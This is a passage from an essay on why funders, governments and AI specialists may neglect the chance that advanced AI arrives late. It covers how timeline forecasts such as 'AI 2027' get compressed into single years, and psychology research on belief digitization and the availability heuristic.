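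Coefficient Giving has also set aside money to study the question. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes the funder's $10 million to $30 million call for proposals on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. That is 1% to 3% of what the funder is giving to GiveWell's recommendations this year.

In *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more*, from August 2026, a grantmaker who works on alternatives to animal protein argues that funders in areas such as animal welfare and global health are making the opposite mistake, because they haven't adjusted their strategies to a serious chance, perhaps 25% to 60%, of transformative AI within five years. In the grantmaker's view, they are preparing quite well for a large influx of money from people made rich by AI, but much less well for AI changing the problems they work on. The post compares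 this with the 2024 US election, when health and climate funders mostly failed to prepare for a roughly even chance of a Trump victory and then lost a great deal of government funding. The grantmaker wrote quickly and was only about 70% confident in some version of the claim. But if these funders do accept those odds, their plans leave out the early dates in their own forecasts.

### Governments and the people who advise them

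Planning for late arrival can also go too far. In March 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried in issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, about policies that would pay off only if powerful AI came soon. He himself expected it soon, probably before January 2029, but had so far advocated only measures that would be useful whether it arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. These "no regret" actions, as he called them, included independent testing of AI systems, better government monitoring of the economy, and more investment in electricity and chip manufacturing.

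He worried that they would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. Such an early arrival might call for extremely strict security at AI companies, compulsory testing by outsiders before release, or dramatic public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI. All of these would have drawbacks if AI came later. Strict security would make work slow and unpleasant, and companies might drop it after a few years. Compulsory testing could provoke a backlash, as a proposed California AI safety law (SB 1047) did in 2024. Officials who had heard alarming warnings that didn't come true might ignore the next ones.

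Clark was giving late arrival a great deal of weight, and arguably too much. Someone who supports only policies she would never regret has ruled out every policy that does badly at any date, however well it does at the others. Suppose that compulsory testing brings a benefit $B$ if AI arrives by January 2029 and is a pure cost $C$ if it doesn't. On Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast, with its 28% chance of arrival by then, testing is worth having if

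$$0.28\,B > 0.72\,C$$

or when the benefit is more than about 2.6 times the cost. She would still regret it 72% of the time. If early arrival threatens a catastrophe that testing could help prevent, a ratio of 2.6 isn't hard to reach.

Ord suggests that the US government may have planned for too short a period when it began restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2022. The restrictions make it harder for Chinese companies to train powerful AI, but they also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. By 2035 China would have had 13 years to do so, and Ord thinks the restrictions may well have backfired by then. He says the White House considered this danger while drafting the restrictions but was focused on shorter timelines.

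If this is right, the policy does good if advanced AI arrives early and harm if it arrives late, and a planner who looked only at the first few years would see only the benefit. How much that matters depends heavily on the forecast, since Ord gives late arrival more than twice the probability that Kokotajlo did in March. But Ord cites no record of the White House's discussions, and officials may have had other reasons for acting quickly. China also had its own reasons to want domestic chips, so it is hard to know how much of its progress by 2035 would be due to the restrictions. The example is plausible, but someone would need to see the drafting papers to confirm it.

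Ord told 80,000 Hours in July that governments in general give far too little attention to the possibility that AGI could come very soon. He thinks this is a bigger mistake than the overconfidence about early dates he sees among some of his colleagues. He also worries that a minister who hears "we don't know" will take it as permission to assume whichever date is most convenient. Wiblin, who interviewed him, said that some people in government do think AI might come soon, but that their belief has almost no effect on what the government does. This may not be any one official's fault, since institutions are slow to change direction.

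### The people who specialise in AI

Ord thinks the much smaller group working to make the arrival of AI go well is probably underrating work that takes five or more years to produce results. His examples include starting new fields and organisations, writing books, foundational research, PhDs, training students and working up to a senior position in government. He bases this on seeing many more appeals for work aimed at very early arrival than for work aimed at late arrival. He admits that the full portfolio of work is hard to know. Appeals are an imperfect guide to it, since people often appeal for work they think too few others are doing.

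One reader of Ord's essay gave almost exactly that reply, arguing that specialists don't hedge enough against early arrival either. The reader thought too many of them are trying to solve alignment, which they are less likely to manage if AI comes soon, and too few are trying to delay AI. The reader had also seen almost no research on how to solve the other problems AI could cause if there were little time before it arrived.

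The two complaints could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Ord's is about how long projects take, while the reader's is about whether the results would be ready in time and useful if AI came early. A researcher could neglect late arrival by avoiding a five-year project because it seems too slow, and also neglect early arrival by instead writing short papers about problems that society will take decades to resolve.

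The most direct evidence for Ord's side is anecdotal. One campaigner for a pause in AI development describes people who gave up promising projects that might not have peaked until 2029, then spent months looking for something faster that turned out to be worse. Many of them seemed to think their work wouldn't count unless they finished it by the median date. A reader who disagreed with much of her argument accepted that people plan too much around a median year. Both are reporting impressions, and the campaigner was also arguing for a pause, which she says would be useful whenever advanced AI arrives. Nobody has counted how many projects ended this way or checked whether their replacements were worse.

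The public evidence supports a fairly modest version of Ord's claim. Career advisers and AI funders do mention late arrival, and much of what they support would still be useful if it happened. They have published much less about how they would use the extra time, beyond having a backup plan and doing work that is useful whenever AI arrives. The evidence doesn't show how much good work has gone undone as a result, or even that specialists give late arrival less weight than their own forecasts imply, because few of them publish both a forecast and a full list of what they support. A large funder could find out by having its grantmakers record, for every proposal they accept or reject, when it would start to produce benefits and how likely they think it is that AI will have arrived by then.

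## Why forecasts are passed on as single dates

Planners who don't study the forecasters' own charts hear a year from a colleague, a newspaper or a podcast. The version they hear may leave out the forecast's range, its conditions and even the event it was about. A funder who hears only the year can't match her plan to the full forecast.

A headline can leave out much of a forecast. Lifland and colleagues headed their November 2026 forecast "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They were forecasting a superhuman AI researcher, which might set off an intelligence explosion (a burst of very rapid progress as AI takes over the work of improving AI) but isn't the same event. The headline also omits the range of dates and the condition that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their methods gave central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, so one method's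 central date falls outside 2027. The opening paragraphs restore most of this, but a planner who hears about the post second-hand may only get "2027".

### How *AI 2027* got its year

The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, because its authors have published their old forecasts and explained their choices. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists those forecasts year by year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group started the first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, but the scenario still had 2027 in its title when it came out that April. Lifland's median by then was 2031.

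When he announced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander gave two reasons for keeping the year. 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a four-in-five chance that events would go more slowly. He was open about this from the first day, subtitling the announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

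Another co-author later explained in more detail that the draft was nearly final when Kokotajlo changed his mind, and that moving every event by a year would have taken a lot of work. The group meant the scenario to express Kokotajlo's view, because they thought one person with the final say would do better than a committee. The co-author saw nothing wrong with using the most likely year, as long as it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it. The co-author also thought it would have been reasonable to push for a date between the authors' medians.

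One reader objected that 2029 or 2030 would have been more honest, and that people would dismiss the forecasters after 2027 as tech enthusiasts who are always wrong. Someone else replied that if disaster could come much sooner than people expect, it is prudent to warn them about the early date, even if it has less than a 50% chance.

That is a good reason to publish a warning, but readers need to know they are reading one. On the scenario's front page, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their "best guess" and say they are aiming for predictive accuracy. They also stressed their uncertainty in several places, but they did not add a note at the front explaining what the year meant until November 2025.

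The website's layout added to the problem. Daniel Filan, interviewing Lifland for AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), said that visitors basically read the story and have to click through to the appendices for the numerical forecasts. A reader who stops at the end of the story sees only one path and one set of dates.

Detailed scenarios have another problem, which a reader raised in a discussion of *AI 2027*. If an author builds a story by repeatedly asking what will most likely happen next, the story will tend to finish too early. Suppose AI has to pass through four stages, and each stage independently has a 50% chance of taking six months, a 30% chance of taking one year and a 20% chance of taking two. The most likely length of each stage is six months, so the story ends after two years. But the chance that all four stages go that fast is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. The median total is three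 and a half years, and the most likely total is four.

One of the authors replied that by "mode" they meant the most likely year in their forecasts, so the title's date wasn't chosen this way. This is still a reason to be careful with dates from any scenario in which nothing goes unexpectedly slowly.

### What the newspapers reported

In late 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of the apocalypse. The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, but the story's opening sentence is about AI that can write code autonomously and so speed up its own development. That milestone would come much earlier than the one in the headline, and the two could be years apart even if AI does destroy humanity.

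The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that it was once confident advanced AI would arrive in 2027. It also complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Mirror had compared an old mode (the single most likely year) with a new median. In November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030". Comparing that with the title of the scenario, AI 2027, suggests that his forecast moved by three years, but his median had moved by only two, from 2028.

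This mistake can make a forecast seem to move later when it hasn't changed. A newspaper that reported the mode of Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast one month and its median the next would have announced a two-year delay even if he hadn't changed his mind.

The authors were partly to blame, and they admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or new mode very prominently. Their website also opened on Lifland's settings. They labelled the settings as his, but the same four newspapers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. They have since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

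The displayed date wasn't exactly Lifland's median either. The model produced it with every input set to its median value, and the result can differ a lot from the median of all the model's possible outcomes. Suppose AGI needs two breakthroughs, and each independently has a 50% chance of happening by 2032. With both inputs at their medians, the model gives 2032. But the chance of both happening by then is only 25%, so the true median is later. Lifland then adjusts the model's output by judgement. In January 2026 he put the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model did, and top-expert AI about a year and a half earlier.

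Some of the reporting was careful. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo's explanation that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published", and added that he was still very uncertain. The quotation contains the correction, but readers need to know the difference between a mode and a median to see why it matters.

A forecast also needs the date it was made. In 2021, Lifland's median for AGI was 2060. In April 2025 it was 2031, and by November of that year it was 2035. Anyone who still gives 2060 or 2031 as his median is passing on a view he no longer holds.

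### The missing condition and the missing definition

The AI Futures Project's forecasts since August 2026 assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so a planner has to add her own estimate of deliberate delay. Suppose a forecast gives a 20% chance of late arrival on the technical assumption, and she thinks there is a 15% chance that governments will hold AI back until after 2036. Her chance of late arrival should then be

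$$0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.20 = 0.32$$

or about one in three, when the quoted forecast would have told her one in five. (Both inputs are invented.)

For the earlier forecasts, even this correction isn't possible. Lifland and colleagues admitted in August that they hadn't been clear about which question they were answering. Their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but they hadn't thought much about it and some had assumed the opposite. So it is unclear how much of the 24% chance Kokotajlo gave in March to arrival after January 2037 comes from regulation and treaties, and how much from the difficulty of the technology.

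A forecast's definitions can be vague even before anyone quotes it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but has to work out what "powerful AI" means from several of the company's statements before the prediction can be checked. It also says that predictions of some intermediate steps would have been welcome. A planner who hears only "AGI by early 2027" can't tell whether her project would still be useful after that date.

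The loss of ranges from forecasts explains the neglect of late arrival better for some planners than for others. A minister may see only a headline. Specialists in AI safety, the group that Ord worries about, can look up the whole distribution in a minute, and many of them know the forecasters, but they can still overlook it. The AI Futures Project wrote its clarification partly because people other than journalists had also misunderstood how its views had changed. After the November forecast, Mowshowitz worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility. He considered a plan bad if it needed more time than that, but also if it assumed 2027 and had no fallback in case AI took longer.

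A single early date can also lead people not to prepare at all, because someone who finds 2027 absurd may dismiss the whole forecast.

### Why analysts supply one number

In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) describes how economists, too, report exact predictions that their data and assumptions can't support. They usually justify this by saying that their audience insists on it. When Manski presented early work on reporting ranges in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him that clients need a single figure. In 2010 Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), told him that Congress would be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty in its official predictions.

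The Congressional Budget Office estimates how proposed laws will affect the US federal budget. In March 2010, it and a congressional tax committee predicted that the Obamacare health reform and an accompanying bill would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Most reporters treated the figure as a fact. In 2017, the same two bodies predicted that a bill to repeal part of the reform would cut deficits by $337 billion over ten years. That time they warned that the estimates were uncertain and said they had aimed for the middle of the possible outcomes, but they gave no figures for the possible error.

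They could have been far off. Manski cites the economist Alan Auerbach, who wrote in 1996 that the uncertainty about tax changes is often so great that an honest analyst could report half or twice the published number. If that were true of the 2010 estimate, anything from $69 billion to $276 billion would have been defensible.

Government statistics about the present often omit uncertainty too. US agencies publish growth, unemployment and household income as single figures, only occasionally with a measure of sampling error and with no measure of other errors. In 1963, Oskar Morgenstern suspected that the agencies feared losing funding if Congress began to doubt their numbers.

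Manski considers three defences of the practice. The first is that the public can't cope with uncertainty, but he finds the evidence for this weak because people differ a lot in how they deal with uncertainty. The second is that assuming one outcome saves effort. It does, but it may lead to a worse decision. The third is that a shared number may help people coordinate when they would otherwise handle the uncertainty in different ways. He thinks these arguments work at most in limited circumstances.

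He suggests that the CBO publish a low and a high estimate, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, and keep a central figure if the law requires one. Institutions can evidently resist the demand for a single number. The Bank of England already publishes its growth forecasts as a fan chart, which spreads out to show the range of possible outcomes, and climate scientists put considerable effort into quantifying their uncertainty.

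AI forecasters have already done much of what Manski asks. Kokotajlo and Lifland publish full distributions, which the CBO doesn't. But the incentive Manski describes is still visible in the titles of their work, since a year is much easier to remember and repeat than a chart. Publishing the range also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it.

### The line down the middle of the cone

Weather forecasters learned this in Florida. The US National Hurricane Center maps an approaching storm with a widening cone that shows where the storm's centre will probably go over the next few days. In 2004 the map also had a line down the middle of the cone, marking the forecast track.

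In August of that year, the line for Hurricane Charley pointed to the Tampa Bay area. The storm turned early and came ashore well to the south, near Punta Gorda. Many people there said it had surprised them, although they had been inside the cone and under an official warning. The line probably wasn't the only cause of their surprise, because Charley also strengthened a lot in its last few hours over the sea, so even people who had expected a hurricane faced a worse one than they had prepared for.

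Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, studied that season, when five named storms struck the state. They interviewed officials and media figures, searched Florida newspapers and analysed 962 public comments on the cone. They concluded that many people misread the map despite the forecasters' efforts to make it easy to use, and identified design features that probably contributed. People who write to a weather agency aren't a random sample, so the comments are better evidence of how people misread the map than of how many do.

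The hurricane centre now also offers the cone without the distracting line, but broadcasters can still choose the version with it, and viewers may still focus on the middle of a cone that has no line. Broad and colleagues recommended testing forecast graphics more rigorously on the public before using them. The same advice would suit charts of AI arrival, where readers have to find the median on a curve and may never look at the tail.

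### Whether people do better with a range

Experiments on weather forecasts give some reason for optimism. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked participants to act as the manager of a road maintenance company and decide whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if they froze. Some participants saw only the forecast overnight low, while others also saw an estimate of the uncertainty or advice on what to do.

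A single temperature isn't enough for this decision. If salting costs one-sixth of the penalty, the manager should salt whenever the chance of ice is above one in six, even if the most likely low is above freezing. Across three experiments, people who saw the uncertainty salted more often when they should have, wasted less money on salting when the risk was too low to justify it, and trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only a single temperature grew more reluctant to act on them than people who had seen the uncertainty.

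The manager faces the same kind of choice as a funder considering a slow project. But the participants made many decisions and soon learned how each one turned out. A funder planning for AI gets no such practice and has much less reason to believe the probabilities.

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, on whether disclosing uncertainty reduces trust. One of them ran on the BBC News website. The experiments compared figures presented without uncertainty with figures that came with a numerical range or a verbal warning. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was verbal. For an analyst who worries about looking unsure, a numerical range seems safer than a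 vague phrase.

These experiments concerned facts, such as migration figures, for which the plausible range is fairly narrow. Readers might be less forgiving of a forecast that runs from next year to after 2050, so the results weaken the claim that the public can't tolerate ranges but don't show that it would tolerate one this wide.

### What to say instead of a year

Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's distribution to a clever policymaker, who eventually says that Kokotajlo has no idea when advanced AI will arrive, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks her summary understates how informative the forecast is but is still much better than "four years".

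For lay audiences, he has suggested a sentence to the effect that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Someone else proposed three numbers, the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, because American colleges already describe their applicants' test scores with ranges of this kind. Here is how much each summary would tell a listener about the late part of Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast:

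| Summary | What it conveys about late dates |
|---|---|
| Mode: 2028 | Nothing |
| Median: 2030 | Half the probability lies later, but not how much later |
| Three numbers: late 2028, 2030, late 2036 | One chance in four of arrival after 2036, or never |
| 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 | One chance in ten beyond the upper end |
| Ord's sentence | Some chance of arrival after 2040, of unknown size |

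The three numbers suit the question of late arrival almost perfectly, as long as the listener knows what they mean. If she takes the outer two as limits, she will conclude that AI cannot arrive after 2036. The word "probably" makes Ord's sentence harder to misread in this way, but the sentence is so loose that it fits both Kokotajlo's forecast and Ord's own, which are very different. "Can't rule out" also understates the chance Kokotajlo gave to arrival before 2030, which was well above one in four even in March.

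The person who had asked Ord for advice doubted that any of this would work. He had tried telling friends that advanced AI could well arrive between 2030 and 2040, and they seemed to find the answer pathetically vague. He thought more than 90% of people would find three numbers even more confusing than two. This is one person's impression, and the road-salting experiments suggest that people may make better decisions with a range even if they grumble about it. But a friend asking out of curiosity probably won't sit through an explanation of percentiles.

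A planner has a more specific need, so a forecaster can give her a more specific answer. If she is considering a project that will finish in January 2033, the forecaster can tell her that it has a 37% chance of finishing before AI arrives, according to Kokotajlo's March forecast. She can use that number without understanding medians or the shape of the curve, though she may still reason as if the likelier outcome were certain.

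### When the named year passes

Naming a year also puts the forecaster's reputation at risk. Ord remarks that academics may hope people will hear the year as a median, but most people hear it as the date from which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because many people have heard of the scenario and many reporters presented it as a firm prediction.

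Forecasters lose credibility when the year they named passes without advanced AI, which is also when there is still time to prepare. Ord includes this in his description of a late world, where people who work on catastrophic risks may have lost much of their influence because the public thinks events have discredited them. A funder comparing slow projects should allow for this, since an institution that depends on public trust in AI warnings would be worth less in 2040 if the warnings of the 2020s looked like false alarms.

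One reader urged the AI Futures Project to rename the scenario prominently, so that the public would notice the authors' change of mind before 2027 arrived. The group shared the worry but thought a new name would sacrifice a lot just to draw attention to something it had been saying from the start. Instead, it planned a second large scenario, set around Lifland's later median, so that people would associate the group with more than one year.

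Events have since made the old title look more accurate. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the world was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, and in November they used 2027 in a headline again. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, critics could cite two failed predictions, although the first gave only the single most likely year and the second was conditional.

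Forecasters could protect themselves by always giving, along with the year they name, the chance that it will pass uneventfully. Someone who had heard that Kokotajlo gave 2028 a 73% chance of passing uneventfully would have no reason to feel misled in January 2029.

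## How people reason as if the likeliest case were certain

A planner can know the full range of a forecast and still plan for one date. For example, she might give a median of 2030 for AI's arrival and add, correctly, that there is about a one in four chance it comes after January 2037 or never. A minute later, she turns down a ten-year project on the grounds that AI will be here before it finishes. She remembers the one in four chance but doesn't use it in her decision.

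Psychologists call this *belief digitization*, which means treating the likelier of several possibilities as certain when reasoning onward from it. Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015), in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, give the example of a furry animal in the distance. There is a 70% chance that it is a rabbit and a 30% chance that it is a skunk. If 80% of rabbits hop and 2% of skunks do, the chance that the animal will hop is

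$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.02 = 0.566$$

or about 0.6. Someone who has settled on a rabbit ignores the skunk and answers 0.8.

The error is fairly small because skunks hardly ever hop. It would be much larger if the question were whether the animal will smell. Suppose that 90% of skunks smell and 1% of rabbits do (these numbers are invented). The correct probability is then about 0.28, but someone who assumes the animal is a rabbit answers 0.01. A slow project is like the smell question, because nearly all of the project's value depends on the less likely case.

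### Snails and bacteria

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people do this. They asked online participants about a lake that had lost both its sculpin fish and its crayfish. One species of snail could have caused both losses, or two other species could have caused one each. Most participants found the single species more convincing. Participants then estimated the chance that the lake also had a bacteria problem.

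The researchers varied how often lakes had bacteria under each explanation. In one version, lakes "occasionally" had bacteria whichever explanation was true. In a second, lakes with the single species "usually" had bacteria, and in a third, lakes with the pair "usually" had them. Anyone who gives both explanations some weight should raise her estimate of the chance of bacteria when either explanation makes them more likely.

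In the first experiment, participants only chose the explanation they preferred, so they might have thought the pair too unlikely to matter. In the second experiment, participants estimated probabilities. The 72 people who consistently rated the single species at least as likely as the pair gave it a 66% chance on average and the pair 34%. They still ignored the pair when they estimated the chance of bacteria.

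Experiment 3A stated the odds outright, at about 65% for one species and 35% for another, and the less likely species still didn't raise the estimates. In Experiment 3B, the researchers also told participants that "occasionally" meant about 20% of the time and "usually" about 80%. This time the less likely species did make a difference. These are the average estimates of the chance of bacteria:

| Experiment | Bacteria occasional in both cases | Usual in the likelier case only | Usual in the less likely case only |
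|---|---|---|---|
| 1: choose an explanation | 51% | 72% | 49% |
| 2: rate both explanations | 60% | 71% | 59% |
| 3A: odds of the causes stated | 66% | 71% | 61% |
| 3B: every probability stated | 34% | 65% | 48% |

So people can take the less likely case into account, and seem to know that they should. In Experiment 3B, participants raised their estimates by 14 points, about two-thirds of the 21 points implied by the stated numbers. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people treat the question as a maths problem when they have all the numbers, and otherwise rely on intuition.

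Part of the difference may have a more ordinary explanation. In Experiment 3A, participants put the chance of bacteria at 66% even when bacteria were only "occasional" in both cases, so they must have taken the word to mean fairly often. Changing it to "usually" for the likelier species raised their estimate by only 5 points. Changing it for the less likely species would have raised the estimate by only about 3 points even if they had given that species its proper weight, and so small an effect is hard to detect in answers that vary this much. Experiment 3A is therefore weaker evidence of belief digitization than it looks.

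Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020) later reported eight studies in *Belief digitization*, including some of the earlier results. The pattern held whether one hypothesis was more likely because it was simpler, fitted the evidence better or had been given a higher probability by the researchers. They think people digitize because it is hard to simulate what would happen in several hypothetical worlds. A planner valuing a ten-year project has to do this, imagining 2037 both with and without transformative AI.

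### Forecasting the stock market

The experiments closest to AI forecasting are about asset prices. In *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, Johnson and Hill (2017) told participants that a foreign government might raise or cut public spending, and described how each decision would probably affect the US stock market. In one experiment, they said analysts gave a 70% chance of a spending increase and a 30% chance of a cut. Participants then forecast a stock index three months ahead.

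Participants forecast an average market rise of 0.3% when neither decision was likely to push the market up, and 3.6% when the likelier decision would help it. When only the less likely decision would help, they forecast 0.4%, barely more than when neither was likely to. Weighting that decision by its 30% chance would have produced a forecast of about 1.75%.

Participants may have been forecasting the single most likely value of the index, in which case they were right to ignore the 30%. Johnson and Hill reply that nearly everyone would have had to read the question that way, because the result would have shifted if even half of them had forecast an average. In a separate experiment, they asked for the probability that the market would rise, which rules out this explanation. When the less likely decision would help the market, participants' average estimate rose from 29% to 30%, but by their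 own stated odds it should have risen to about 38%.

Participants who reported more investing experience or knowledge did no better. But all the participants were members of the public, and Johnson and Hill say that much greater expertise might help.

Digitizing is sometimes sensible. Johnson and Hill point out that long chains of reasoning quickly become unmanageable if people carry every possibility through every step, and that someone who can follow only one possibility should usually follow the likeliest. This is good advice when roughly the same amount is at stake in each case, but not when judging a slow project, because the planner will think through only the likeliest case, in which the project achieves nothing.

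Other researchers have found the same habit in how people learn from evidence. Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, gave participants several explanations of how some data might have arisen. The most common response was to put full weight on whichever explanation fitted the data best.

In *Propensities and Second Order Uncertainty*, Dewitt, Fenton and colleagues (2020) gave 131 people a puzzle about a hit-and-run taxi. Nine of the ten taxis that matched a partial licence plate were green, but a witness who had been right in four of five tests said the taxi was blue. The best response is to think blue somewhat likelier than before and to trust the witness somewhat less. A majority of participants said they had assumed that one of the uncertain facts was true. About a quarter assumed that the witness was right, and then raised their estimate of the witness's accuracy.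 A planner who takes arrival by 2030 as settled could make the same circular mistake by trusting forecasters more because they predicted it.

### When people do consider the less likely case

A funder has to make a decision, and people may take more care over decisions than over predictions. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* (Chen, Ross and Murphy, 2014) describes a professor who has room in her bag for one careers book and can't remember which student she is about to meet. There is a 65% chance that the student is a science major and a 35% chance of a business major. The first book would be useful to 65% of science majors but only 3% of business majors. The second would be useful to 41% of science majors and 78% of business majors. The first is better if the student is certain to be a science major, but the second is better overall because it has a 54% chance of being useful,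 compared with 43% for the first.

Participants made the better choice 56% of the time in problems like this one. When the researchers added a third option that was good only in the less likely case, 70% of choices went to the option that did fairly well in both cases. That share is much higher than belief digitization would predict.

But many participants also picked the all-round option when they shouldn't have. When the likelier case had a 90% to 95% chance, the best option for that case was also the best overall, yet they picked the all-round option 24% of the time in the first experiment and 34% in the later ones. They seem to have averaged the numbers without paying much attention to the odds. After allowing for this, Chen and colleagues estimate that people really combined the cases about 25% to 40% of the time. Someone who averages like this would give late arrival too much weight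 if its probability were only 5%.

These participants could also see every payoff, as in Experiment 3B. A funder reading a proposal rarely has a table of how much good the project would do at each arrival date. She is more likely to have a median date and a description in words, which is closer to the experiments in which people ignored the less likely case.

Training may help too. Hayes and Chen, in *Clinical expertise and reasoning with uncertain categories*, gave clinical psychologists, clinical psychology graduates and other graduate students cases with an uncertain diagnosis. On clinical cases, both groups with clinical training changed their predictions when the less likely diagnosis was relevant. AI specialists might likewise take less likely arrival dates into account, though clinicians get much more practice, since they see many patients and often learn what was wrong with them.

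People also pay more attention to possibilities that frighten them. Zhu and Murphy (2013), in *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction*, had 31 students read short stories. In one, a man's sore throat was probably a minor infection, but it might have been a cold in some versions and cancer in others. The dangerous possibilities raised students' estimates of related outcomes, such as surgery, by about 9 points, while the harmless ones had no reliable effect.

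Ord may have left his book unwritten because he gave too much weight to the unlikely and frightening case that he had less than five years. That may fit his story better than belief digitization does, since someone who rounded an 80% chance of having five years up to certainty would have started writing. This assumes his forecast was similar when he decided there wasn't time.

Other planners think early arrival is both likely and dangerous. Zhu and Murphy tested a similar case by making the dangerous possibility the likelier one. In the first set of stories, students accepted that it was the likeliest only 34% of the time. When students did accept it, they gave some weight to the harmless alternatives. The effect was about 6 points after a correction for differences between the stories, and it wasn't reliable without that correction. So fear of early AI needn't make planners ignore late arrival,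 but the evidence is weak either way.

### "AI by about 2030, so is a ten-year project worth starting?"

Suppose a funder accepts Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast and is considering a project that would run from January 2027 to January 2037. Her reasoning could go like this:

1. She reads the forecast correctly. The median is 2030, and there is a 24% chance that AI won't have arrived by January 2037.
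2. She asks whether the project will finish before AI arrives, and answers "probably not". This is also correct.
3. She asks what the project will achieve. To answer, she imagines AI arriving in about 2030, with the project less than half finished, and concludes that it will achieve almost nothing.
4. She rejects it, without having asked how much good it could do in 2045.

The mistake is in the third step, where "probably not" became "no". Suppose the project has an 80% chance of success if it finishes before AI arrives, and a 2% chance of being useful otherwise. (Both numbers are made up.) Its overall chance is

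$$0.24 \times 0.80 + 0.76 \times 0.02 \approx 0.21$$

which is about ten times the 2% she had in mind. The project might still not be worth funding at 21%, but she should compare it with the alternatives at 21%.

The funder could make this mistake without deciding to plan around the median. Suppose she asks whether AI will arrive before a given project finishes. It probably will only if the project finishes after the median date. If she treats the likelier answer as certain, she judges every project exactly as a median planner does. If she instead asks which year AI will arrive and treats the likeliest year as certain, she plans around the mode.

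The experiments gave people two or three distinct possibilities, while a forecast of AI arrival covers dozens of years. People may find it harder to treat the most likely year as certain, if they know that AI will probably arrive in some other year, than to treat a rabbit as certain when its probability is 70%. But a yes-or-no question about a deadline reduces that range to two possibilities, and funders often ask such questions.

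Most participants were also members of the public or students, who spent a few minutes on stories that didn't affect them. A funder may spend weeks on a large grant and has colleagues who can object. But the experimenters always stated the less likely possibility, while people in a funding meeting might not mention late arrival at all.

### A test with AI forecasts

None of these experiments used forecasts of AI arrival, so the claim that belief digitization makes planners neglect late dates rests on analogy. A fairly cheap experiment could test it directly.

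A researcher could recruit grantmakers and career advisers who work on AI, with members of the public for comparison. Each participant would first state her own probabilities for when advanced AI will arrive, then rate short project proposals from 0 to 100 for how much good she expects them to do. The proposals would differ only in how useful the project would be if advanced AI arrived before 2037 and if it arrived later.

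Suppose one version would do 10 points of good if AI is late and another would do 60, and the two would do equal good if AI is early. A participant who gives late arrival a 24% chance should rate the second version 12 points higher. If she rates them the same, she is ignoring the chance she gave to late arrival. Half of the participants would see these payoffs as numbers and half in words, as in the snail experiments. If only those who see numbers take late arrival into account, funders could fix much of the problem by adding a few boxes for these numbers to their grant forms.

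The researcher should also vary when the projects finish. If a participant weighs the whole forecast, her ratings should fall gradually as the finishing date moves later. If she treats one date as certain, they should drop sharply around that date, whether it is her median or her most likely year.

Participants may disagree about how much good a project would do at each date, for instance because they think work matters more if AI comes early. The researcher could ask for those estimates a week after the ratings, so that the question doesn't prompt participants to do the sum beforehand. She could then compare each person's ratings with those their own estimates imply. If specialists' ratings match, belief digitization isn't the reason they neglect late arrival.

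## How recent progress draws attention to early dates

News about AI may influence which arrival date a planner thinks of and then treats as certain. People who follow AI hear about a new model every few weeks. Each release makes it easier to picture advanced AI arriving in 2028, but hardly any news does the same for a first arrival in 2045.

### Judging by what comes to mind

The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, tested it by playing people recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Listeners who tried to write down the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Of another 99 listeners, who were asked whether their list had more men or more women,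 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

The heuristic often works, because common things are usually easier to remember. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples memorable, as fame did here. An incentive to be accurate may not help much. In a different experiment, most people wrongly thought that letters such as K appear more often at the start of a word than in third place, and Tversky and Kahneman found the same error when they paid participants for accuracy.

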